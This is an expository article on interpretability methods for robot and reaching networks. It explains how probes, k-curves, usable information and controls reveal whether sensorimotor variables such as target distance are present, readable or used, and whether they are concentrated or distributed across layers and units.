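# How information about sensorimotor variables is distributed across the layers and units of trained networks

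## What does it mean for sensorimotor information to be spread out or concentrated?

A neural network that steers a car or moves a robot arm takes in numbers from sensors and puts out numbers that drive motors. Between them are layers of intermediate numbers. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what these numbers represent, by adjusting the network until it produces the right movements. Researchers want to know where the network holds the quantities it needs for the task, such as how far away the target is, how far the elbow is bent, or whether the gripper should close. The distance to the target might be concentrated in a single intermediate number, or spread across a thousand that each carry a small part of it. Neuroscientists have debated the same question about brains for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

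### A small network that reaches

A network might control an arm that moves in a flat plane and has a shoulder, an elbow and a gripper. An overhead camera supplies the position of a target as two numbers, and sensors in the joints supply two angles. The network uses these four numbers to compute a speed for each joint and a command that opens or closes the gripper.

The four inputs go to a layer of, say, eight *units*, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function called a nonlinearity. The layer is "fully connected" because every unit receives every number from the layer before. A common nonlinearity is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's *activation*, a word also used for the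 list of all eight results. This list is $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, where $x$ is the list of inputs, $W$ has one row of weights per unit and $b$ lists the biases. The outputs are weighted sums of the activations plus constants, $y = Vh + c$. The network is *feedforward* because signals pass through it once, with no internal loop, and it is also a *policy* because it maps observations to actions.

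Working policies can be nearly as simple. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) studies a policy that guides a metal loop along a curved wire without letting the loop touch the wire. The network passes a camera image through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and then through two fully connected layers of 400 and 200 units. It outputs three numbers: how far to move forward, how far to move sideways, and how much to turn.

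A *sensorimotor variable* is any quantity of the body, the scene or the movement that a controller must track or set. In the small network, the elbow angle is *sensed* because it is one of the inputs. The distance from gripper to target is *inferred* because no single input contains it and the network has to compute it from all four. The closing of the gripper is *commanded* because the network itself produces it. These categories depend on the wiring. If a camera filming the arm replaced the joint sensors, the elbow angle would be inferred too.

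### Three claims inside "the network encodes x"

The claim that a layer "encodes" the distance to the target can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not settle whether the others are true.

The weakest claim is that information about the distance is *present*, meaning that knowing the activations narrows down what the distance could be. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states this as a condition on mutual information, $I(h; x) > \delta$ for some positive $\delta$, which doesn't depend on any method of reading the layer. The condition is very easy to meet, because every layer of a feedforward network is a function of the input, so an early layer will carry some information about nearly everything in view. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, gives the example of the retina, whose signals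 contain the identity of the object in front of the eye but need a good deal of further processing before that identity can be read off simply. The review also notes that a person's heart rate represents their excitement by the same weak standard.

A stronger claim is that the variable is *simply readable*. Here one fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed readouts and a tolerated error $\varepsilon$, and asks whether some readout in the family gets close enough. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of large robot policies, writes the condition as

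$$\inf_{\gamma \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, d(\gamma(a), x) \,\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is the activation, $\gamma(a)$ the readout's estimate and $d$ the size of the error. The usual family is weighted sums plus a constant, and a *probe* is a readout of this kind that a researcher fits to recorded activations. The usual score is R², the share of the variable's variance that the probe predicts on data held back from the fitting (1 is perfect, 0 no better than always guessing the mean). There is a good reason to favour weighted sums. A unit in the next layer begins by computing one, so whatever a linear probe can recover, the next layer can pick up in a single step.

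Still, how readable a variable is depends on the family of probes. Suppose two units whose activations can be negative carry the target's sideways and forward offsets from the gripper, $u$ and $v$. Together they determine the distance exactly, as $\sqrt{u^2 + v^2}$. But if the offsets $(u, v)$ and $(-u, -v)$ are always equally likely, no weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ predicts the distance better than guessing the mean distance every time, so a linear probe scores zero.

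The strongest claim is that the network *uses* the variable, meaning that changing what the layer holds about it changes the behaviour. In the small network, suppose that unit 5 tracks the target's distance perfectly, but the output weights in $V$ that multiply unit 5 are all zero. A probe would find the distance, yet the arm would move exactly as it does without that unit. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze whose internal states might hold the texture of the walls in a perfectly readable form, though nothing in its search for food depends on texture. Use therefore depends on the whole system, and looking at a layer alone cannot establish it. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) warns neuroscientists that the word "representation" carries an unstated claim of use, because it implies that other regions read the information out. Testing for use takes an intervention,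 such as an *ablation*, in which a researcher removes a unit, a layer or a direction and measures what changes.

A network cannot use information that is absent, but it can use information that no linear probe finds. For example, later layers may use $u$ and $v$ to compute the distance and slow the arm accordingly. The claims therefore do not form a sequence in which each one requires the one before it.

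### Concentrated, distributed and redundant

Suppose a layer of four units carries the distance to the target, $d$, and three other quantities, $p$, $q$ and $r$. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all four quantities vary by the same amount and are uncorrelated.

| How the layer holds $d$ | Activations of the four units | R² for $d$ from the best single unit | R² for $d$ after losing unit 1 |
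|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | $d,\; p,\; q,\; r$ | 1 | 0 |
| Distributed | $d+p+q+r,\; d+p-q-r,\; d-p+q-r,\; d-p-q+r$ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Redundant | $d,\; d,\; p,\; q$ | 1 | 1 |

A variable is *concentrated* when a few identifiable units carry it, and *distributed* when many units carry it jointly, each contributing a little. In the distributed layer above, adding all four activations cancels $p$, $q$ and $r$ and leaves $4d$, and each additional unit available to a probe raises R² by another quarter. A variable is *redundant* when several separate sets of units each carry it well enough alone. Both concentrated and distributed variables can be redundant. With activations $d+p$, $d-p$, $d+q$ and $d-q$, no single unit gives the distance, but the average of either the first pair or the last pair does.

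The classic definition of "distributed" is stricter than everyday usage. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted two schemes. A local scheme has one unit for each thing represented. In a distributed scheme, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many things. A layer with a hundred copies of the distance $d$ doesn't meet the second condition, because each unit represents only $d$. Finding that a hundred units respond to distance is therefore not enough to show that the code is distributed, since the units may be copies.

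Finding one sharply tuned unit does not show that a code is concentrated, since the rest of the layer may also carry the variable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which experimenters could still decode task variables from the population after excluding the individually selective neurons. They conclude that whether to study single units or the population is itself a hypothesis to test. Artificial networks can also be highly redundant. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports that in image classifiers, many randomly chosen subsets of a layer's units do about as well on new tasks as the whole layer. In one network, the activations of a random tenth of the units were more than 90% similar to the full layer's on a standard similarity measure.

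Information can also be concentrated at one scale and spread out at another, so its distribution across layers has to be described separately from its distribution across units. Hinton and colleagues described their scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale" because different modules handle different kinds of content, while every item within a module is spread over all the units. Similarly, a policy could hold the target's position only in its middle layers but spread it across every unit in those layers.

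The number of units that carry a variable can also differ from the number of dimensions it occupies. A weighted combination of a layer's units is a *direction* in the space of its activations, and several such combinations span a *subspace*. The variable $d$ lies along the direction of unit 1 in the concentrated layer and along the direction that weights all four units equally in the distributed layer. Each is a single direction, so a variable can be one-dimensional and still involve every unit in the layer.

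### Reordering and rotation

Rotating the concentrated layer in the table (strictly, applying an orthogonal transformation) and doubling all its values gives the distributed layer. If a network behaves identically before and after such a change, then "concentrated" describes only the choice of coordinates, not anything the network does.

A fully connected layer always has one such freedom, the order of its units. Swapping units 3 and 7 of the small network, by exchanging their rows in $W$, their biases in $b$ and their columns in $V$, leaves the output unchanged for every input. The eight units can be ordered in 40,320 ways, all of which give the same policy. Training starts from random weights and works the same way at every position, so no ordering is more likely than another, and neighbouring units need not have anything in common.

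Lillian and colleagues divided the layer just before the outputs into ten groups of adjacent units, partly because convolutions preserve spatial information, so neighbouring units should represent similar things. This reasoning holds for a convolutional layer, where a unit's position corresponds to a place in the image, but not for a fully connected layer further on. There the ten groups are arbitrary, as Lillian and colleagues grant they might be.

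Rotation allows a wider range of changes to the units without changing the outputs, but whether it can be used depends on the nonlinearity. Without the ReLU, $h = Wx + b$. For any rotation $Q$, we can replace $W$ and $b$ by $QW$ and $Qb$, and $V$ by $VQ^{-1}$. The two changes cancel, so the outputs stay the same, although each unit now carries a different mixture. The same is true of any invertible matrix. In a purely linear stretch of a network, whether one unit or all of them carry the distance therefore does not affect behaviour.

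With the ReLU restored, $Q^{-1}$ no longer cancels $Q$, because ReLU is applied between them. Suppose two units have pre-ReLU sums of (0, 1) for one input and (0, 2) for another. ReLU leaves both pairs unchanged, so the inputs stay distinct. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, it rotates the pairs to (−1, 0) and (−2, 0), and ReLU then maps both to (0, 0), so no later weights can recover the difference.

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which transformations of a layer's units pass through the nonlinearity. For ReLU, these are reorderings combined with scaling each unit by a positive factor. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the general lemma that only reordering and rescaling pass through any nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately and is not a straight line.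 The lemma does not cover the gated layers in language models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but those layers also permit only reordering and rescaling.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls the units of such a layer a *privileged basis*. The nonlinearity encourages variables to line up with single units during training, but stronger pressures may work against this. One is superposition, the paper's term for a network packing more variables into a layer than the layer has units, so that they cannot all have a unit to themselves.

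Godfrey and colleagues tested whether the nonlinearity makes a practical difference. They counted how many units of an image classifier responded to a nameable visual concept, then rotated the activations and counted again. In a standard ResNet-50, the count fell as the rotation grew. It did not fall in a version without the ReLU at the point of rotation, and it rose in another architecture with no nonlinearity there. Both of these networks had far fewer nameable units than the standard ResNet-50 at every rotation.

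It is less clear whether training finds the same units each time. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that they matched better unit by unit than after a rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that trained networks, matched unit by unit, agreed less than untrained ones did, except for the narrowest networks. Both results can hold, because single units can match better across networks than random directions do and still be far from a fixed set that every training run reproduces. All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, so for controllers it is only a reason to examine single units.

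### Large robot policies, and feedback through the world

Most of the recent attention to robot policies has gone to *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Engineers usually build a VLA by further training an existing image-and-text model on recordings of robots at work. The part that processes images and text is called the *backbone*. Many VLAs add a separate *action expert* that generates the movement.

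*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* mainly studies MolmoBot, which has a backbone and an action expert with 36 layers each. The backbone receives the instruction and images from two cameras, one fixed and one on the wrist, but no joint readings. Each camera supplies the current frame and a frame from eight steps earlier. The action expert receives the joint readings and a block of random noise, which it refines in ten passes into a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. Each of its layers also draws on the backbone layer at the same depth, but no information flows back to the backbone. The backbone therefore has to infer the gripper's position, while the action expert can compute it from the joint angles. The action expert can get information about the target's location only from the backbone.

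A VLA also splits its inputs into tokens and keeps a separate list of activations for each one, so a location now means a layer, a token, and a unit or direction. In the backbone, researchers often read the *residual stream*, a running total to which each layer adds its result. Elhage and colleagues class it among the places with no privileged basis, so it makes more sense to ask how many of its directions hold the distance than which single unit does. Even there, the freedom to rotate may not be complete. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in these models, breaks this symmetry in its own way.

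Within one chunk, MolmoBot is feedforward if its ten passes are treated as a single sequence. It does not store its past actions. Over a *rollout*, one complete run of the task, there is still a feedback loop through the world. Moving the arm also moves the wrist camera, so the policy's actions affect the next images and joint readings it receives.

One consequence is that a network can use the current state of the world in place of a memory. MolmoBot has to work out afresh at each chunk whether it is reaching, grasping, carrying or placing. When the experimenters froze the arm in the middle of a reach, the share of steps that commanded a closed gripper rose by 43 percentage points. Freezing it during placing lowered the share by 68 points. The experimenters hypothesize that MolmoBot treats a still arm as a cue to grasp or release because the arm stands still in the training demonstrations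 when the gripper acts.

The loop also reverses the effect of some interventions. When the experimenters wrote a false wrist angle into the action expert, the wrist turned the opposite way. When they held the false angle at every step, the wrist ended up rotated against it by 1.0 to 1.3 times its size. Similarly, if a thermostat's thermometer reads three degrees too warm, the room settles three degrees too cold. The experimenters call this a compensation effect, and they distinguish variables that directly set a movement, such as the gripper command, from variables that act as estimates of the current state, such as wrist angle and distance. Editing an estimate moves the arm only through the correction that follows.

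Finally, feedback can correlate variables that would otherwise be separate. Suppose the small arm has learned to move at a speed proportional to its distance from the target. The sensed approach, the inferred distance and the commanded speed then rise and fall together over a rollout, so a unit that carries any one of them will appear to carry all three when probed.

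## How does a probe measure what a layer or a unit carries?

Probing uses regression to predict a sensorimotor variable from a network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method to computer vision as a way to follow a network layer by layer. Many language model researchers then adopted it, and most of the advice and warnings about probing come from them. Some of that advice needs adapting for studies of arm movement.

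### From recordings to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the eight-unit layer of the small reaching network carries the distance to the target. She runs the policy for a few hundred rollouts with the target in different places, and at every time step $t$ she stores the activations $h_t$ and the distance $x_t$. A simulator gives the distance exactly, but on a real arm somebody has to measure it. With a VLA, she also has to decide which tokens to use. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) probes a VLA named π0.5 for how far a task has progressed, averaging over the tokens to get one list of activations per layer and time step.

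Next she sets aside data for testing. Consecutive steps of a rollout are nearly identical, so a random split of the steps would put near-copies of the test data into the training data. Holding back whole rollouts avoids this. If the rollouts take place in different rooms, holding back whole rooms is safer, since a probe can otherwise learn facts about each room. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* splits its simulated houses into five groups and, for each group, tests a probe fitted on the other four.

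The height of the table differs between the study's scenes but not within one, so part of a probe's score for an object's position can still come from identifying the kind of scene. Subtracting each scene's average from the true and predicted positions lowered R² for the target from 0.75 to 0.57, while R² for the gripper stayed at 0.92.

The usual fit is ridge regression, which chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

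$$\sum_t \left(x_t - w^\top h_t - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ discourages large weights. Without it, a probe on a layer with hundreds of correlated units tends to fit noise in the training data by giving similar units large weights of opposite sign. The researcher picks $\lambda$ using only the training rollouts. Scaling every unit to the same variance before fitting also makes sense, because otherwise the penalty falls hardest on units with small activations, even though the scale of a ReLU unit is arbitrary.

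On the rollouts she held back, the score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \hat{x}_t)^2}{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2},$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{x}$ the mean. R² can be negative on held-out data if the predictions are worse than the mean. It also depends on how much the variable varies. Suppose a probe is typically wrong by 2 cm. If the distance has a standard deviation of 10 cm over the test data, R² is 0.96. If the researcher tests only the last moments before the grasp, where the standard deviation is 2.5 cm, the same 2 cm error gives 0.36. A comparison between two layers is therefore safe only on the same states, and an error in centimetres is worth reporting next to R².

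### One unit, k units, the whole layer

Fitting the probe separately at each layer shows where in the network the variable is readable. To see how many units carry it, the researcher can fit the probe to one unit at a time, then to the best pair, and so on up to the whole layer. The *k-curve* is a plot of R² against the number of units $k$.

A worked example shows why it is needed. Let $x$ have variance 1, and let each unit's activation be $wx$ plus independent noise of variance 1. In a feedforward network this "noise" is mostly the unit's response to everything other than $x$. The units are interchangeable, so the best way to combine $k$ of them is to average them. The average is $wx$ plus noise of variance $1/k$, and the share of its variance that comes from $x$ is

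$$R^2 = \frac{w^2}{w^2 + 1/k} = \frac{k w^2}{1 + k w^2}.$$

One unit with $w = 3$ gives $9/10$. Thirty-six units with $w = 0.5$ also give $9/10$, because $kw^2 = 36 \times 0.25 = 9$. We can now compare two layers of 36 units, one with one strong unit and 35 that ignore $x$, and the other with 36 weak units.

| Units the probe may use | R², one strong unit | R², 36 weak units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
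| 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A whole-layer probe gives 0.90 for both layers, but the k-curve is flat for the concentrated layer and climbs slowly for the distributed one.

If a single layer contains both the strong unit and the 36 weak ones, the best single unit still scores 0.90, and the whole layer scores about 0.95. A probe refit without the strong unit still scores 0.90. So the k-curve measures how few units are enough to read the variable, and a researcher can detect redundancy only by removing the best units and refitting the probe.

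The best $k$ units are hard to find because there are so many combinations. The wire-loop policy described earlier has a layer of 200 units, and there are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five of them. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compares several faster ways to choose units in language models. The simplest ranks the units by how well each does alone and keeps the top $k$. Another fits a probe to many units, discards those with the smallest weights, and repeats with fewer. For small $k$, an exact search can also find a set and prove that it is optimal.

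Ranking units one at a time can greatly underestimate what they carry together. Suppose unit 1 carries $x + s$ and unit 2 carries only $s$, an unrelated quantity with the same variance as $x$. Unit 1 alone gives an R² of 0.5 and unit 2 alone gives zero, but subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 recovers $x$ perfectly. Probe weights are also an unreliable guide to which units carry the variable, since the best probe here gives unit 2 a weight of −1 even though unit 2 carries no information about $x$.

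A unit can also score well by chance. With 1,000 units of pure noise and 100 independent samples, the best unit will reach an R² of about 0.1 on the samples used to choose it. Units therefore have to be chosen on the training rollouts, as $\lambda$ is.

Gurnee and colleagues used the method on more than 100 properties of text in seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, detecting properties such as the presence of the compound "social security" required a combination of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code. They did not claim that these neurons respond to nothing else, because no test set covers everything a neuron might respond to. The method gave different results at different depths of the same network,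 which is a good reason not to expect a single result for a whole controller.

They applied it only to activations that come straight out of a nonlinearity, where single units have a special status. In a residual stream, the k-curve would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, so counting directions is better. The MolmoBot experimenters fit a probe, remove its direction from the activations, and fit a new probe to what is left, up to 32 times. If R² collapses after one removal, a single direction held everything that a linear probe could find. If R² declines slowly, many directions hold the variable.

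### Why the score can rise with depth

It is natural to picture a layer's R² as the amount of information that has reached it. This picture conflicts with a basic theorem. The *data-processing inequality* states that no computation on some data can increase its mutual information with anything else. If each layer computes its activations only from the previous layer, then

$$I(h_2; x) \le I(h_1; x) \le I(\text{input}; x),$$

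so information about the distance can only stay level or fall with depth. Yet probe scores often rise. Alain and Bengio found that the classes in their classification task became steadily easier to separate with a linear probe at deeper layers.

The theorem covers all the information that unlimited computation could extract, while a linear probe extracts only what a weighted sum can. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. A message and its encrypted version contain the same information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computing power could turn either into the other. But a reader who cannot break the code can learn those plans only from the decrypted message.

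Their definition makes information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors. A predictor $f$ sees the activations $h$ and returns a probability distribution over $x$, written $f[h]$. The average surprise of the best predictor in the family is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(x \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[h](x)\right],$$

and *usable information* is the amount by which access to $h$ reduces this surprise:

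$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to x) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(x \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(x \mid h),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor sees nothing. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear predictions with a bell-shaped error of a fixed width, then surprise is squared error plus a constant (for a suitable width), and the usable information works out as R² times the variance of $x$. A linear probe's R² is thus already a measure of usable information for one particular family of readouts.

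Xu and colleagues say that usable information violates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to testing datasets, says that nothing is violated, because computing a feature only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is over wording, since the inequality still holds for mutual information and never applied to R².

The offsets $u$ and $v$ from the previous section show the effect in a controller. If the next layer replaces them with the distance $\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, the score of a linear probe for distance rises from 0 to 1 between the layers. The score for the sideways offset $u$ falls from 1 to 0, and this drop does reflect lost information, because the distance doesn't determine which side the target is on.

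Some rises in probe score follow from the network's architecture alone. Alain and Bengio attribute theirs to the last layer, which is a linear classifier and so requires linearly separable input. Likewise, the joint speeds in the small network are weighted sums of the final activations, so a linear probe for commanded speed will score 1 on that layer even if the network is untrained. Probe results are more interesting for variables that the output doesn't require to be linearly readable.

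Scores for single units can rise even more freely from layer to layer. A unit that averages the 36 weak units of the example would have an R² of 0.90, although no unit in the previous layer exceeded 0.20. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) measured the mutual information between individual units of an image classifier and simple properties of the image. They sampled 250 units per layer and showed the network 1,500 images. Averaged over units, information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer and information about edge orientation peaked in the fifth. As Muratore and colleagues point out, the data-processing inequality limits only the information in a layer as a whole, so it doesn't limit these averages over single units.

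In modern architectures, whether the data processing inequality holds depends on what counts as "the previous layer". In a large policy with skip connections, each block adds its output to the residual stream, so that $z^{i+1} = z^i + f^i(z^i)$. The residual stream $z$ satisfies the inequality, since each $z^{i+1}$ is a function of $z^i$. The block outputs $f^i(z^i)$ can violate it, because block 5 can use information in the stream that is missing from block 4's output. The activations on a single token can also violate it, because attention copies information from other tokens. For example, the activations on the word "mug" in the instruction can come to hold the mug's position, which was originally available only from the image. A rise in the information on one token may therefore be a transfer from elsewhere in the same network.

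Sensor readings can also enter a network at a later layer. MolmoBot's joint readings bypass the backbone, so R² for a joint angle can rise sharply in the action expert. The inequality then compares the action expert with the backbone's activations and the joint readings together. Interpreting any rise in a layer-by-layer plot therefore requires knowing which inputs arrive at that depth.

### What to compare a score with

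In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks how a researcher should interpret a probe's score of 87.8. The number means little by itself because it depends not only on the network but also on the probe, the data used to fit it, and how easy the variable is to predict from the input.

A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the layer carries. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model, by training probes to predict parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they also trained probes to predict random labels. Each word in the vocabulary had one label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with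 a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it learned the random labels almost as well as the parts of speech. The gap between the two scores, which they call *selectivity*, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer and that the probe uses it.

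Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) dispute this reasoning in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They object that the random task is an odd basis for comparison, since it must always give a word such as "love" the same label, whereas in real sentences the word can be a noun or a verb. Belinkov reports their further argument that the most powerful probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. This is right for testing whether information is present, but not for testing whether it can be read out simply, because a powerful probe can itself perform the computation that the network may or may not have performed. Finding where a controller makes a variable available to its next layer therefore calls for a linear probe.

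The random-label test has to be adapted for robot data. Memorising words helped a probe on held-out sentences because the same words occurred there again. In robot data, scenes and objects recur instead. If the researcher holds out whole scenes, little of what a probe memorises will recur in the test data, so a probe fitted to shuffled labels should score around zero or below there. A clearly positive score would mean that the split leaks information between the training and test data.

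Another comparison is to run the probe on an untrained copy of the network, with the same architecture but random weights. Random weights mix the inputs but lose little of the information in them. In the small network, the eight sums before the ReLU are different mixtures of four inputs, so even with random weights a linear probe can almost certainly recover the elbow angle exactly. A perfect score on those sums is therefore no evidence that training had any effect. Hewitt and Liang's probe scored 96.3% on a version of ELMo with its context-processing layers untrained, within a point of its score on the trained layers. Training can also be followed by a loss of information. Muratore and colleagues found that the deeper units of a trained image classifier had less information about contrast than untrained ones, and they interpret this as training having pruned it away.

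Finally, the researcher can fit the same probe directly to the raw input. If it already predicts the elbow angle perfectly from the joint sensors, a high R² in the first layer doesn't show that the network has made the angle easier to decode. If it fails on the camera's pixels but succeeds ten layers up, the network has made the variable easier to decode. One can also estimate how well the variable can be predicted by training a dedicated network on the input, which Belinkov lists among the possible upper bounds. If the probe does far worse than that network, either the layer has lost information about the variable or it holds that information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

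### Variables that move together

None of these controls accounts for the correlations that feedback creates, such as those among distance, elapsed time and task phase in a normal reach.

Correlated variables can badly mislead a probe. If distance and elapsed time have a correlation of 0.95 across the recorded data, a layer that encodes only elapsed time gives an R² for distance of $0.95^2$, or about 0.90. The two layers in the worked example had the same score, but they did carry the variable. The k-curve doesn't reveal the mistake, because elapsed time may be encoded in one unit or in fifty. Shuffled labels don't reveal it either. Random labels are unrelated to both elapsed time and distance, so a probe that relies on elapsed time will pass the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it presents high selectivity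 as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

Bhardwaj and colleagues' progress probe predicts the fraction of a successful demonstration that remains at each step, $1 - t/T$. An accurate probe might be using elapsed time, the position of the arm, or how much of the task is done. The researchers raise an alarm when the probe's estimate falls behind the schedule of an average successful run. If the probe used only elapsed time, its estimate would always match the schedule, and the alarm could not separate failing runs from successful ones. But when a failing run was paired with a successful one, the failing run got the higher alarm score about 78% of the time (chance is 50%), both in simulation and on real robots. So the probe responds to something about the state of the task, though this result doesn't identify what.

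*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a statistical remedy, a conditional version of usable information that counts only what the activations add to a variable the researcher already has. In practice, she can predict both the distance and each unit's activation from time, subtract the predictions, and use what is left of the activations to predict what is left of the distance. The score for the layer with only a clock drops to zero. The score for the layer with one strong unit drops from 0.90 to about 0.47, because time already accounted for most of the variation and the unit's noise makes up more of what is left. The method works, but it gets weaker as the correlation grows, and a linear correction won't fully remove the effect of time if its relation to distance is curved.

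A related control holds time fixed instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it in language models, where the property of interest is more common early in a chain of reasoning than late, so a probe could rely on position. The researchers shuffled the true labels only among states at the same position in the chain. This lowers a probe's score if it separates states at the same position, but not if it relies only on position. All 50 of the main probes scored lower after the shuffle. For a robot, the equivalent control would shuffle distances among rollouts at the same time step.

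The better remedy is to collect data that includes cases where the target variable changes independently of the variables it could be confused with. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If the other examples are all names of non-politicians, the probe cannot distinguish "politician" from "anything political", and if they are random words, it cannot distinguish "politician" from "person". For a robot, a simulator can produce the needed cases by changing one variable while holding the others fixed. Moving the target in the middle of a reach changes the distance but not the elapsed time. Holding the arm still keeps the distance constant while time passes.

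The MolmoBot experiments varied the positions of the gripper and the target independently, since the two normally converge. Each of 945 scenes combined five placements of the target with ten poses of the arm, and activations were recorded after each jump to a new combination. Neither the gripper's nor the target's horizontal position predicted the other's (R² of at most 0.02), so a probe for one could not succeed by finding the other.

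To test a probe for contact between gripper and object, they interrupted natural rollouts, held the arm fixed and moved the object in one-centimetre steps, either into an open gripper earlier than usual or out of the gripper's grasp. The probe, fitted only to natural rollouts, still detected contact well above chance. In case it was responding to the state of the fingers, they also forced the gripper closed during the early touches, and detection did not get worse. They ran the opposite check by forcing the gripper open as the object moved away, but this left only 24 usable cases, which they consider too few for a firm comparison.

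Success in such a test is more informative than failure. An object that jumps into the gripper is unlike anything in the training data, so if the probe fails, the layer may never have carried information about contact, or it may normally carry it but behave differently on such unusual input.

Moving objects in the scene cannot separate every pair of variables. If the small arm's speed depends only on the distance, no choice of inputs will change one without changing the other. A researcher who wants to know which of the two a unit carries then has to intervene on the activations themselves.

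## How do small feedforward networks divide a sensorimotor transformation among their units?

In the small reaching network, the overhead camera never moves, so a target's position in the image determines its position on the table. An animal's eyes move, so the same spot on the retina can correspond to a target straight ahead or one far off to the side. To reach for what it sees, the animal has to combine the target's position on the retina with the direction its eyes are pointing. Since the late 1980s, neuroscientists have trained small networks on problems like this to explain recordings from brains. Most of these networks have only one or two *hidden layers* (layers between the inputs and the outputs), so researchers can examine every unit.

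### Adding two angles without a unit for the sum

If a target lies at a horizontal angle $r$ from the centre of gaze, and the eye points at an angle $e$ relative to the head, then the target's direction relative to the head is $r + e$. A network that received $r$ and $e$ as two numbers could output their sum with one linear unit. The problem is harder when the output units are *tuned*, meaning that each responds most strongly to one direction and less to others, as many neurons do. A unit tuned to "straight ahead of the head" might have the activation $\cos(r+e)$. This can't be written as a function of $r$ plus a function of $e$, so some hidden units have to combine the two angles.

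A school identity gives one way to do it:

$$\cos(r+e) = \cos r \cos e - \sin r \sin e .$$

Let hidden unit 1 compute $\cos r \cos e$, let hidden unit 2 compute $\sin r \sin e$, and let the output unit subtract the second from the first. With $r = 30°$ and $e = 20°$, unit 1 has an activation of 0.814 and unit 2 has 0.171. The difference is 0.643, which is the cosine of 50°, the correct answer. Without unit 2 the output is 0.814, the cosine of about 35.5°. Yet neither hidden unit stood for the answer, and the size of the error depends on where the eye points:

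| $r$ | $e$ | Correct direction | Direction read from unit 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 20° | 50° | 35.5° |
| 30° | −20° | 10° | 35.5° |
| 30° | 0° | 30° | 30° |

Unit 1 responds identically whether the eye is turned left or right by the same angle, and unit 2 distinguishes the two cases. When the eye points straight ahead, unit 2 outputs zero, so removing it doesn't change the network's output. If all angles around the circle are equally likely, a linear probe for $\cos(r+e)$ gets an R² of 0.5 from either hidden unit alone and 1 from both together.

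For any fixed $e$, unit 1's response to $r$ is a cosine curve with its peak at $r = 0$. Moving the eye multiplies the whole curve by $\cos e$ without moving the peak. This is *gain modulation*, in which one variable scales a unit's response to another without shifting the value that gives the strongest response. Scaling in this layer produces a shift in the output unit, whose peak lies at $r = -e$, so its preferred place on the retina changes as the eye moves.

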